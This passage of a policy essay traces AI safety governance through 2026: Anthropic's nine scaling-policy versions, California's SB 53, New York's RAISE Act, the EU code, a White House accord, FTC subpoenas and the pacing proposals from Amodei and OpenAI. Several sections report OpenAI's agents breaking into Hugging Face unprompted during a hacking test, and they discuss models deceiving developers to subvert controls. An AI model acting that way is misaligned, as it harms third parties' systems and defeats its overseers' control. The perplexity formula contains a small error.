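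The first account fits the American texts better. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from safety, in the sense of aligning AI with human values, to security, in the sense of protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. NIST removed the words "safe" and "responsible" from its sentences. In its most prominent published test, in September 2025, CAISI evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. It also measured how often the models repeated Chinese state narratives.

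In the United States, events have borne out the national security explanation of the rules. The order covers a danger that security agencies already recognised, CAISI has shifted its focus towards foreign adversaries, and more findings stay secret. The center has no permanent head and is named for the goal of advancing superintelligence, so little is left of the continuity that routinization implies.

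In Britain, by contrast, concern about AI risk survived under a security label, although concern about bias and the call to slow down did not. The British institute has "security" in its name, a team that works with the Home Office on crime, and close relations with the intelligence agencies, but its researchers still test whether models can replicate themselves and fund other scientists' work on alignment. This work covers much of what Hogarth feared in 2023. In both countries, an institute's name was a poor guide to its concerns, and the people it hired and the tests they ran were better guides.

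The difference matters most when a machine causes harm without instructions. Security agencies usually look for an enemy, and Trump's order does the same by directing the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Six weeks after he signed it, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. A benchmark of hacking ability might have shown that the research model would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal, but it would not have shown that the model could break into computers on its own during its safety test.

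## From company promise to enforceable law

A safety framework is worded like a rule, but the company that has to follow it also wrote it and can rewrite it. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes used the same point to argue that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws. Someone who can impose an obligation on himself can also release himself from it, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

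Parliaments repeal their own laws too, and people still call those laws binding. A parliament has to follow a known procedure to amend a law, and until it does, judges it cannot instruct apply the old version, even to members of parliament. A rule can therefore bind its author until the author formally changes it, if someone else enforces it.

### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary". When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, the latest version was 3.4, in effect since 8 July. It is the ninth version since September 2023, and five of the nine took effect within 134 days in 2026.

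| Version | In effect from | Main change | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy | New duties |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | Looser timetable |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two research thresholds instead of one | Stricter |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No duty to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser |
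| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the earlier promise to pause but with regular risk reports | Looser on stopping, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may still pause when no rule requires it | Little change, by Anthropic's account |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
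| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel weapons; new rules on updates between risk reports | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | More detailed research threshold; guaranteed access to unredacted risk reports for at least 200 staff, not all with regular clearance | Mixed |

Not all the changes favoured the company. In version 3.2, Anthropic transferred a power from its executives to the trust and promised the trustees regular briefings. It keeps the old versions online, most with a marked-up copy that shows every edit.

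Even so, Anthropic writes the rules, carries them out and judges the results. One goal on its safety roadmap was to build an in-house method for finding ways around its weapons filters that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who compete for its rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and took it off the roadmap thirteen days later. Anthropic assessed the result itself, though its finding may well be sound, since staff compared their automated system with real contests that had run from April to September.

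Frequent amendment also makes successive risk reports harder to compare. Anthropic's August report has a section on how the rules had changed since the previous report. The changes affected two thresholds, the dates a report covers, redactions and review. To judge whether the danger grew between the two reports, a reader first has to work out how much of any difference comes from the new rules.

The trust has limited power to act as the independent lawgiver that the policy lacks. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. But the seven founders will together hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together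 can overrule the trust. One founder, Dario Amodei, also decides as chief executive whether a model's risk is acceptable under the policy, an arrangement that Weber would have recognised as placing the chief partly above the rules.

### How the frameworks became law

Williams and Freund consider the company frameworks a foundation for three pieces of regulation. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended early in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025.

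| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above the same two limits | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts as catastrophe | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, with no figure |
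| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries where these help to assess or reduce the risk; the AI Office gets the full documents |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
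| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Safety standard set by law | None; the developer must follow its own | None; the developer must follow its own | A general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Power to stop a model | No | No | Yes |

The American definition of catastrophe includes far smaller events than those in the 2023 warnings. The 167 deaths in the Piper Alpha fire were more than three times its threshold. The harm must also come from a model doing one of a few things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading its developer's or user's control; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person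 did it. Because the deaths or damage must arise from a single incident, a slow loss of human influence could not qualify.

With a numerical threshold, a prosecutor can argue that a risk falls under the statute without showing that it threatens civilisation. The European definition has no such threshold, which leaves more room for argument but also lets the AI Office consider harms that can't be measured in casualties or dollars, such as voter manipulation.

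### Following one's own rule

Under SB 53, a large developer has to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover the subjects that companies had been writing about since 2023: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of the model's weights, internal governance, and the risks of models that only staff use. The legislature did not set these thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be.

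SB 53 also imposes duties that don't depend on what a company chose to promise. Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The law protects employees who report a serious danger, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

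In February 2026, OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics thought its framework required. A year earlier, the dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation. But OpenAI now had a legal duty to comply with its framework, and the Midas Project alleged that it had broken California law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Only the attorney general can take such a claim to court, so the allegation settled nothing by itself, but a judge could now decide what a sentence in a company's policy meant.

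Yet the company can still change its framework without anyone's consent. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before the company had to apply it. This would apparently have been lawful under SB 53 if Anthropic had published the change with reasons. California can therefore enforce the rule, but the company still writes it. This does not fully answer Hobbes, though a company that breaks its rule and then amends it is now liable for the time in between.

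Another gap is that SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the clearest warning of the year. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or injury and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. The attack injured nobody. The deception clause applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and lawyers could disagree about whether that was also a test designed to elicit deception of OpenAI.

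California and New York each came close to setting its own standard. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators replace much of the text with wording close to that of California's enacted law, which removed the ban and lowered the maximum fines.

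New York added an office whose staff will work on frontier AI full time, collect companies' disclosures and report every year. In Weber's terms, the office may matter as much as the fines, because officials who read every framework will learn things about the industry that an attorney general with many other subjects to cover would not.

### The European exception

The European code also lets developers define their own levels of risk and decide in advance which they will accept. But a developer that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office can disagree with the developer's judgment. The duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act, so a company cannot remove it by amending its own framework. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that does not comply. It has been able to use these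 powers since 2 August 2026, which makes Europe the only one of the three places where bodies outside the company both make the law and enforce it.

Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show by some other means that it does.

The penalties differ even more than the powers. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a European fine of up to €1.5 billion. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.001% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus Anthropic had on hand. A developer that weighed only the fine against a week's delay to a profitable model would pay the fine. If SB 53 works, it is because a state lawsuit would embarrass a company in front of its customers and employees and could make internal documents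 public.

### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary account of good practice, which might go beyond the law or differ from it.

SB 53 may have given Anthropic a further reason to keep two documents. Because a company has to comply with whatever it publishes as its framework, each ambitious promise in that document becomes a possible violation. Anthropic can therefore make careful promises in the document the state can sue over and put its more ambitious aims in the other. OpenAI did much the same with its Frontier Governance Framework.

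On the range of dangers covered, the law preserved more of the original concern than Anthropic's voluntary policy did. The company's compliance framework includes cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which it left out of the voluntary policy in February 2026. A legislature had put those dangers on the list, so Anthropic could not remove them from the framework.

Despite this separation, the voluntary policy is partly subject to the law. California's ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic could drop a voluntary goal without penalty, but if it knowingly misdescribed its safeguards in a risk report, it could not defend itself by pointing out that the report was voluntary.

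### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a developer of frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release, and that stop them from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
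2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the faults they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same kind of check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people responsible for the other three layers and makes sure that someone deals with the problems.

Banks have long organised risk management in roughly this way. If all six companies carried out the accord, some would have to create departments their published frameworks did not mention, since three of the frameworks scored zero for internal audit when Stelling and colleagues graded them.

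The accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that the companies should police themselves. He also compared it to "a constitution", according to Basu. Amodei, who had signed it, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. However, the text mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

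Weber distinguished convention, which people uphold by disapproving of anyone who breaks it, from law, which a dedicated staff enforces by coercion. The accord is a convention. It names offices and calls for reports, but it sets no threshold that triggers action, and nobody outside a company can make it comply. Convention can be powerful in a small group whose members watch each other, and the six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But they are also competitors, and each can do little except complain when another fails to comply.

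The White House has also proposed removing some of the rules that do have an enforcer. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes a plan for federal legislation that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. As of July, it was still only a proposal. If Congress passed a version that covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the main remaining check on a company's safety promises in America might be an older, more general law.

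### When a promise misleads customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company's promise can count as deceptive under this test even if no law required the company to make it.

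Privacy policies became enforceable in this way. In the late 1990s, few American companies had to publish one by law, but many published one anyway, and the FTC began to bring cases against companies that broke their own policies. The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deception, but companies usually settled by accepting an order, often for 20 years, and could then be fined for violating it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it.

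A safety framework only partly fits this pattern. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and few people read a scaling policy before they subscribe to a chatbot. Companies have supplied some evidence that such promises matter. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond in a similar way. A company could also reply that it meant its promise when it made it and changed its mind openly. In its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the FTC treated a change of privacy policy as unfair when the company applied it to data it had already collected. That reasoning is harder to apply to a safety policy, because people who used a chatbot under an earlier version did not hand over anything as definite in reliance on it.

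In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (CBS News). The inquiry had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and confirmed that people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe" (Axios). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could force changes to its models.

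A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and neither report described a finding or formal accusation that a company had broken the law. The requests do show that officials can use a power Congress granted in 1938 to ask for the files behind a voluntary promise. They might also use that power to question a company that publicly signed the White House accord and then never appointed an outside auditor.

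Enforcement of this kind will make companies' lawyers want vaguer promises, because a company can't deceive anyone with a promise it hasn't made. The goals on Anthropic's roadmap are already non-binding. The best remedy is to make companies promise something, as California does with its compulsory framework, but California lets each company decide how strong that promise is.

### Who shapes the law?

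Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied a similar problem in civil rights for much of her career. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do to comply. In *Working Law* (2016), she described how employers responded by setting up equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers presented these as what the law required, although some changed little about who was hired or promoted. Over time, judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Organisations thus helped to shape the law that was supposed to govern them, a process Edelman called legal endogeneity.

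Her evidence included a study, conducted with several colleagues, of more than a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges deferred to such structures more and more often. The Supreme Court went further in 1998, holding that an employer sued over a supervisor's alleged harassment could in some cases defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the protections available. A complaint procedure became an important part of that defence.

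With AI, the companies' influence came earlier. Civil rights lawmakers wrote a ban and employers then filled in its meaning, whereas California's lawmakers took a document that AI companies had already designed and made it compulsory. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. A company has little reason to oppose a law that requires what it already does, especially if the law burdens careless rivals more.

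Lawmakers can reply that they had to start somewhere. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Nobody in 2023 knew how often to test a model or what a useful threshold looked like. Companies learned by trial that testing every three months led to rushed tests and that models did not become dangerous in neat levels. If a legislature had enacted Anthropic's first policy, correcting those mistakes would have taken another bill. Amodei makes a related case for a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a precaution is possible and others adopt it to compete for staff and customers.

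This reply justifies borrowing the frameworks' form, but not letting each developer decide how much protection is enough. A ban on unreasonable risk does not fix any test or threshold in place, and courts apply similar standards to car makers and surgeons, whose methods change every year. With AI, a court would have little past experience to help it judge what was reasonable. That was a fair argument for caution, but New York's legislators had accepted this difficulty when they passed the ban, which was dropped in negotiations with the governor while companies were lobbying against it. Edelman's theory therefore explains the American statutes better than the European Act, where lawmakers kept a duty that does not depend on the developer's own policy.

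SB 53 does not treat compliance with a framework as proof that a model is safe. But if a model contributes to a disaster and the victims sue, the developer will present its framework, risk reports and auditor's letters as evidence that it took reasonable care. If judges accept these documents without asking whether the safeguards worked, the companies' own rules will become the legal standard without any legislature having chosen them.

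## What became of the demand to stop

California and New York can make a company follow its own framework, but neither state can order it to stop building a model. In spring 2023, the people warning about AI mainly asked for development to stop. Within six months, their demand had become a promise to stop under stated conditions. Anthropic was the first to make that promise, and withdrew it in February 2026. By the end of that year, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both written essays again asking for limits on AI development.

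### A pause with conditions

The signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted an immediate halt, and Yudkowsky wanted one with no end date. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. The policy required no pause when it was published, because Anthropic judged that its existing models already had the protection they needed.

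Three people who took the danger of extinction seriously defended this exchange in October 2023. One was Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy and who called his essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. He welcomed the campaigns for a pause but thought they lacked a definite proposal. He argued that a proposal has to explain what would start a pause and what would end it, and that a good scaling policy does both. He also expected companies to find it easier to promise a pause later than to begin one now. Once enough companies had promised, governments could turn the promise into law.

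Paul Christiano conceded more to supporters of a pause. He thought a long, global, well-enforced pause that also covered chip manufacturing would reduce risk more than even very good scaling policies, but he did not think the world was ready to agree to one. He thought pausing large training runs only in the West might do harm, because chips would keep accumulating, which would make the race faster once the pause ended, and some of the work would move to countries with laxer rules.

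Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if it were up to him, the world would pause at once. He argued for scaling policies because they could attract a broader coalition. Only people who already thought the danger was close would support an immediate pause, but someone who doubted that AI would ever become dangerous could still agree that a company should stop if its AI did.

Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He compared Anthropic's policy with ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. In established practice, an organisation first decides how much risk it will tolerate, for example as a yearly probability of a given number of deaths, and then looks for everything that could push the risk above that limit. Anthropic had started with a few dangers and some tests, and had never stated what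 probability of disaster it would accept. Campos also disliked the name "responsible scaling" because it assumes that the company will scale. He feared that politicians would mistake these policies for adequate risk management and lose interest in anything stronger.

Campos was right about the missing figure. When his group graded twelve frameworks two years later, no company had supplied one. The evidence that company policies displaced demands for a pause is more mixed. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies and listed "responsible capability scaling" first among good practices, but it did not ask them to pause. However, no major government had been considering a general pause before Anthropic published its policy, so it is hard to say what the policy displaced. The policy may have had more effect inside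 the movement, where people who might have campaigned for a halt spent their time designing tests and thresholds.

### From rogue states to competitors

Under its first policy, Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency. Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

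In October 2024 Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it had written a much broader exception. It wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, which is the argument from marginal risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the American government for regulation.

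The new exception no longer required the other actor to be a rogue state or a catastrophe to be imminent. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards was enough, and Anthropic expected to have several such competitors. The exception also dropped the duty to consult governments first. Anthropic was now open about a problem it had avoided in the 2023 wording, but its promise now depended on the least careful company in the industry. Anthropic never publicly invoked either exception.

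Few readers would have learned about this from Anthropic's publicity. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new version more flexible and renewed the promise to hold models back until adequate safeguards were in place.

### The promise goes

In February 2026, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic removed its promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. The company argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, and it moved the most demanding protections into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

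Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models appeared before the trial ended. It had hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, but evidence this uncertain persuaded nobody. The second reason was that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which judged that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would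 probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and it deserves some credit for saying openly what it was doing. But its third reason for dropping the promise is also a reason to keep it. A promise to stop until safeguards are ready matters only when they are not ready. If nobody could protect a very capable model from theft by a state, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop for a long time, and people who wanted a pause had supported the policy for that reason.

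Anthropic kept some commitments of this kind. It added an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which was still in the July version. According to TIME, the company promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Both conditions depend on the leaders' judgment, whereas the old promise depended, at least in principle, on whether the safeguards met a written standard.

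### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he had a large personal interest in the outcome. But his explanation is the fullest anyone at the company has given. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he asks readers to treat these policies "as works in progress rather than sacred cows".

His collective-action argument is that a careful company cannot reduce the total danger much by stopping alone. Its competitors would carry on, and it would lose its influence over the industry and its access to the newest models for safety research. Dangerous AI would arrive only slightly later, built by people who worry about it less. He had expected governments to require everyone to pause, but they had not.

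He also argued that the promise distorted judgement inside the company, since a tester who is unsure whether a threshold has been crossed has reason to lean towards deciding that it hasn't when the other answer would make hundreds of colleagues stop work. Staff may also rush to satisfy the letter of a requirement when another precaution would do more good.

The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on guesses about competitors. But it applies to every rule with burdensome consequences. A pilot who reports a fault may ground the plane and strand two hundred passengers, but airlines have kept the rule that faulty planes stay on the ground. They let engineers who don't answer to the sales department decide whether a plane can fly. Anthropic could have tried something similar by giving an outside body the power to declare a threshold crossed, although in 2026 no such body had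 both the expertise and the access to do this.

Williams and Freund largely accepted the reasoning about incentives but gave the new policy a mixed verdict because it left Anthropic to judge itself too often. The change made that criticism more important, because Anthropic had replaced a promise to act with a promise to report, and a report is a weak substitute if nobody independent has to check it.

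### Who had promised what?

Many critics were less upset by the new policy than by what they remembered of the old one. One recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, and that he should hold it to account. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Other critics had relied on the promise when they chose where to work.

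Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He had always described the policies as a route to regulation, and in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment he had suggested that companies include escape clauses in case a less careful rival was about to overtake them. Some critics agreed that he had been consistent. Hubinger similarly said that the case in his own essay had always depended on governments turning the policies into law, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

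Both sides can be right. Karnofsky may have been careful while his colleagues were not, and Anthropic's October 2024 announcement gave outsiders good reason to think the commitment was firm. But the critics should also have noticed that the company could amend the policy whenever its board agreed, and no one was required to hold it to the original commitment.

Hubinger's hope for regulation has only partly come true, because neither California nor New York requires a company's framework to include a pause clause. Anthropic dropped its own pause clause eight weeks after California's law took effect, which the law allowed.

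### Slowing down returns

The demand came back in July 2026 from inside the companies, when employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The signatories warned that automated research might soon speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not say when anyone should use them.

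In early September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The same week, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day a human researcher worked. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nonetheless hoped for a slowdown.

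In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

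He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

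Amodei also explained that he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone well. Slowing down to study their alignment, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two would be far more useful now that models misbehave in ways researchers can examine.

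This is a good argument against a pause whose only purpose is research on models. But in 2023 some people wanted a pause to show that companies and governments could stop at all. If the industry had agreed, when little money was at stake, on a definition of a training run and a way to check compliance, Amodei could have built on that agreement in 2026. Instead, his second step began with a legal problem, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law.

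### Five principles and six weeks

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November. Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and others have summarised. For companies at or near the frontier, the law would

1. require a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
2. require tests by the government or by licensed third parties, and let the government block both releases and internal training;
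3. require evaluators with roughly the access of employees;
4. impose a waiting period, at first of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later models;
5. set capability thresholds that block training or release unless safety and security have improved to match.

The fifth principle restores the pause clause that Anthropic had removed nine months earlier, but applies it to everyone. This is what one would expect from Karnofsky's argument about collective action, and it is some evidence that Anthropic meant that argument sincerely. The evidence is limited because supporting a law is easier than obeying one.

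Amodei also wanted federal law to leave the states free to go further in most areas, and he did not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. If Congress agreed, courts would have less reason to defer to a company's procedures as Edelman described. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both of Amodei's positions. He was less convinced by the premise that careful work can make the risks very small, which he thought Amodei asserted without argument.

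Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model from November until January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and that Amodei said no incident or credible fear of one prompted the delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though staff may use it for safety and security. Parekh adds that more than a hundred technical staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who had already moved. Parekh also reports that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

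Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the steps into a model of how AI progress speeds up further progress. The table gives the model's median results (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
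|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate figure |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as proposed for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By this estimate, the six-week delay slows AI progress by only about 5 to 7 per cent of its length, or two to three days. Staff and their AI agents keep finding better methods while the computers wait, and the training run that starts in January benefits from them. A two-week wait has a much larger effect if the company keeps to it for every new model, because each generation then starts helping with the next one later, and the delays add up. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay, and all these figures have wide margins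 of error. But that delay, the most publicised measure, was probably the least effective at slowing AI down.

That criticism misses part of Amodei's purpose, since he delayed the run mainly to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of work by a hundred extra people could make a model safer even if the model arrived only three days later, though outsiders cannot yet tell whether the work did.

### OpenAI proposes a ceiling

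On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They gave the wish to keep people in control as the reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered that control (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

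Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, noted that in the two essays Amodei worries mostly about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry mostly about how much smarter than people it should become. OpenAI's limits would loosen as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. This too is an if-then commitment, and OpenAI wanted every leading developer to accept it so that careful companies would not fall behind.

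A limit needs a yardstick, and OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*₁ to the first word that actually comes next, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* words, then

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*N*), where *n* = *N*.

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If the probability improves to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4. In practice, companies count fragments of words instead of whole words. The score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, which makes it attractive as an impersonal trigger.

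Perplexity, however, is a poor measure of how AI compares with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models of the time. By this measure AI passed human ability years ago, when it could not yet do everyday tasks such as booking a train ticket. Perplexity also mostly reflects pretraining. Models gain much of their skill at hacking and research afterwards, through reinforcement learning, which does not necessarily lower their perplexity. Companies would also have to score their models on the same text, which none of the models could have seen in training.

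OpenAI seems to recognise some of this, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is closer to the real concern but much harder to express as a number. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and incident reports across countries, with the United States in the lead, so the company may expect governments to fill the gaps. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every leading developer to agree.

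### The case for stopping anyway

Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

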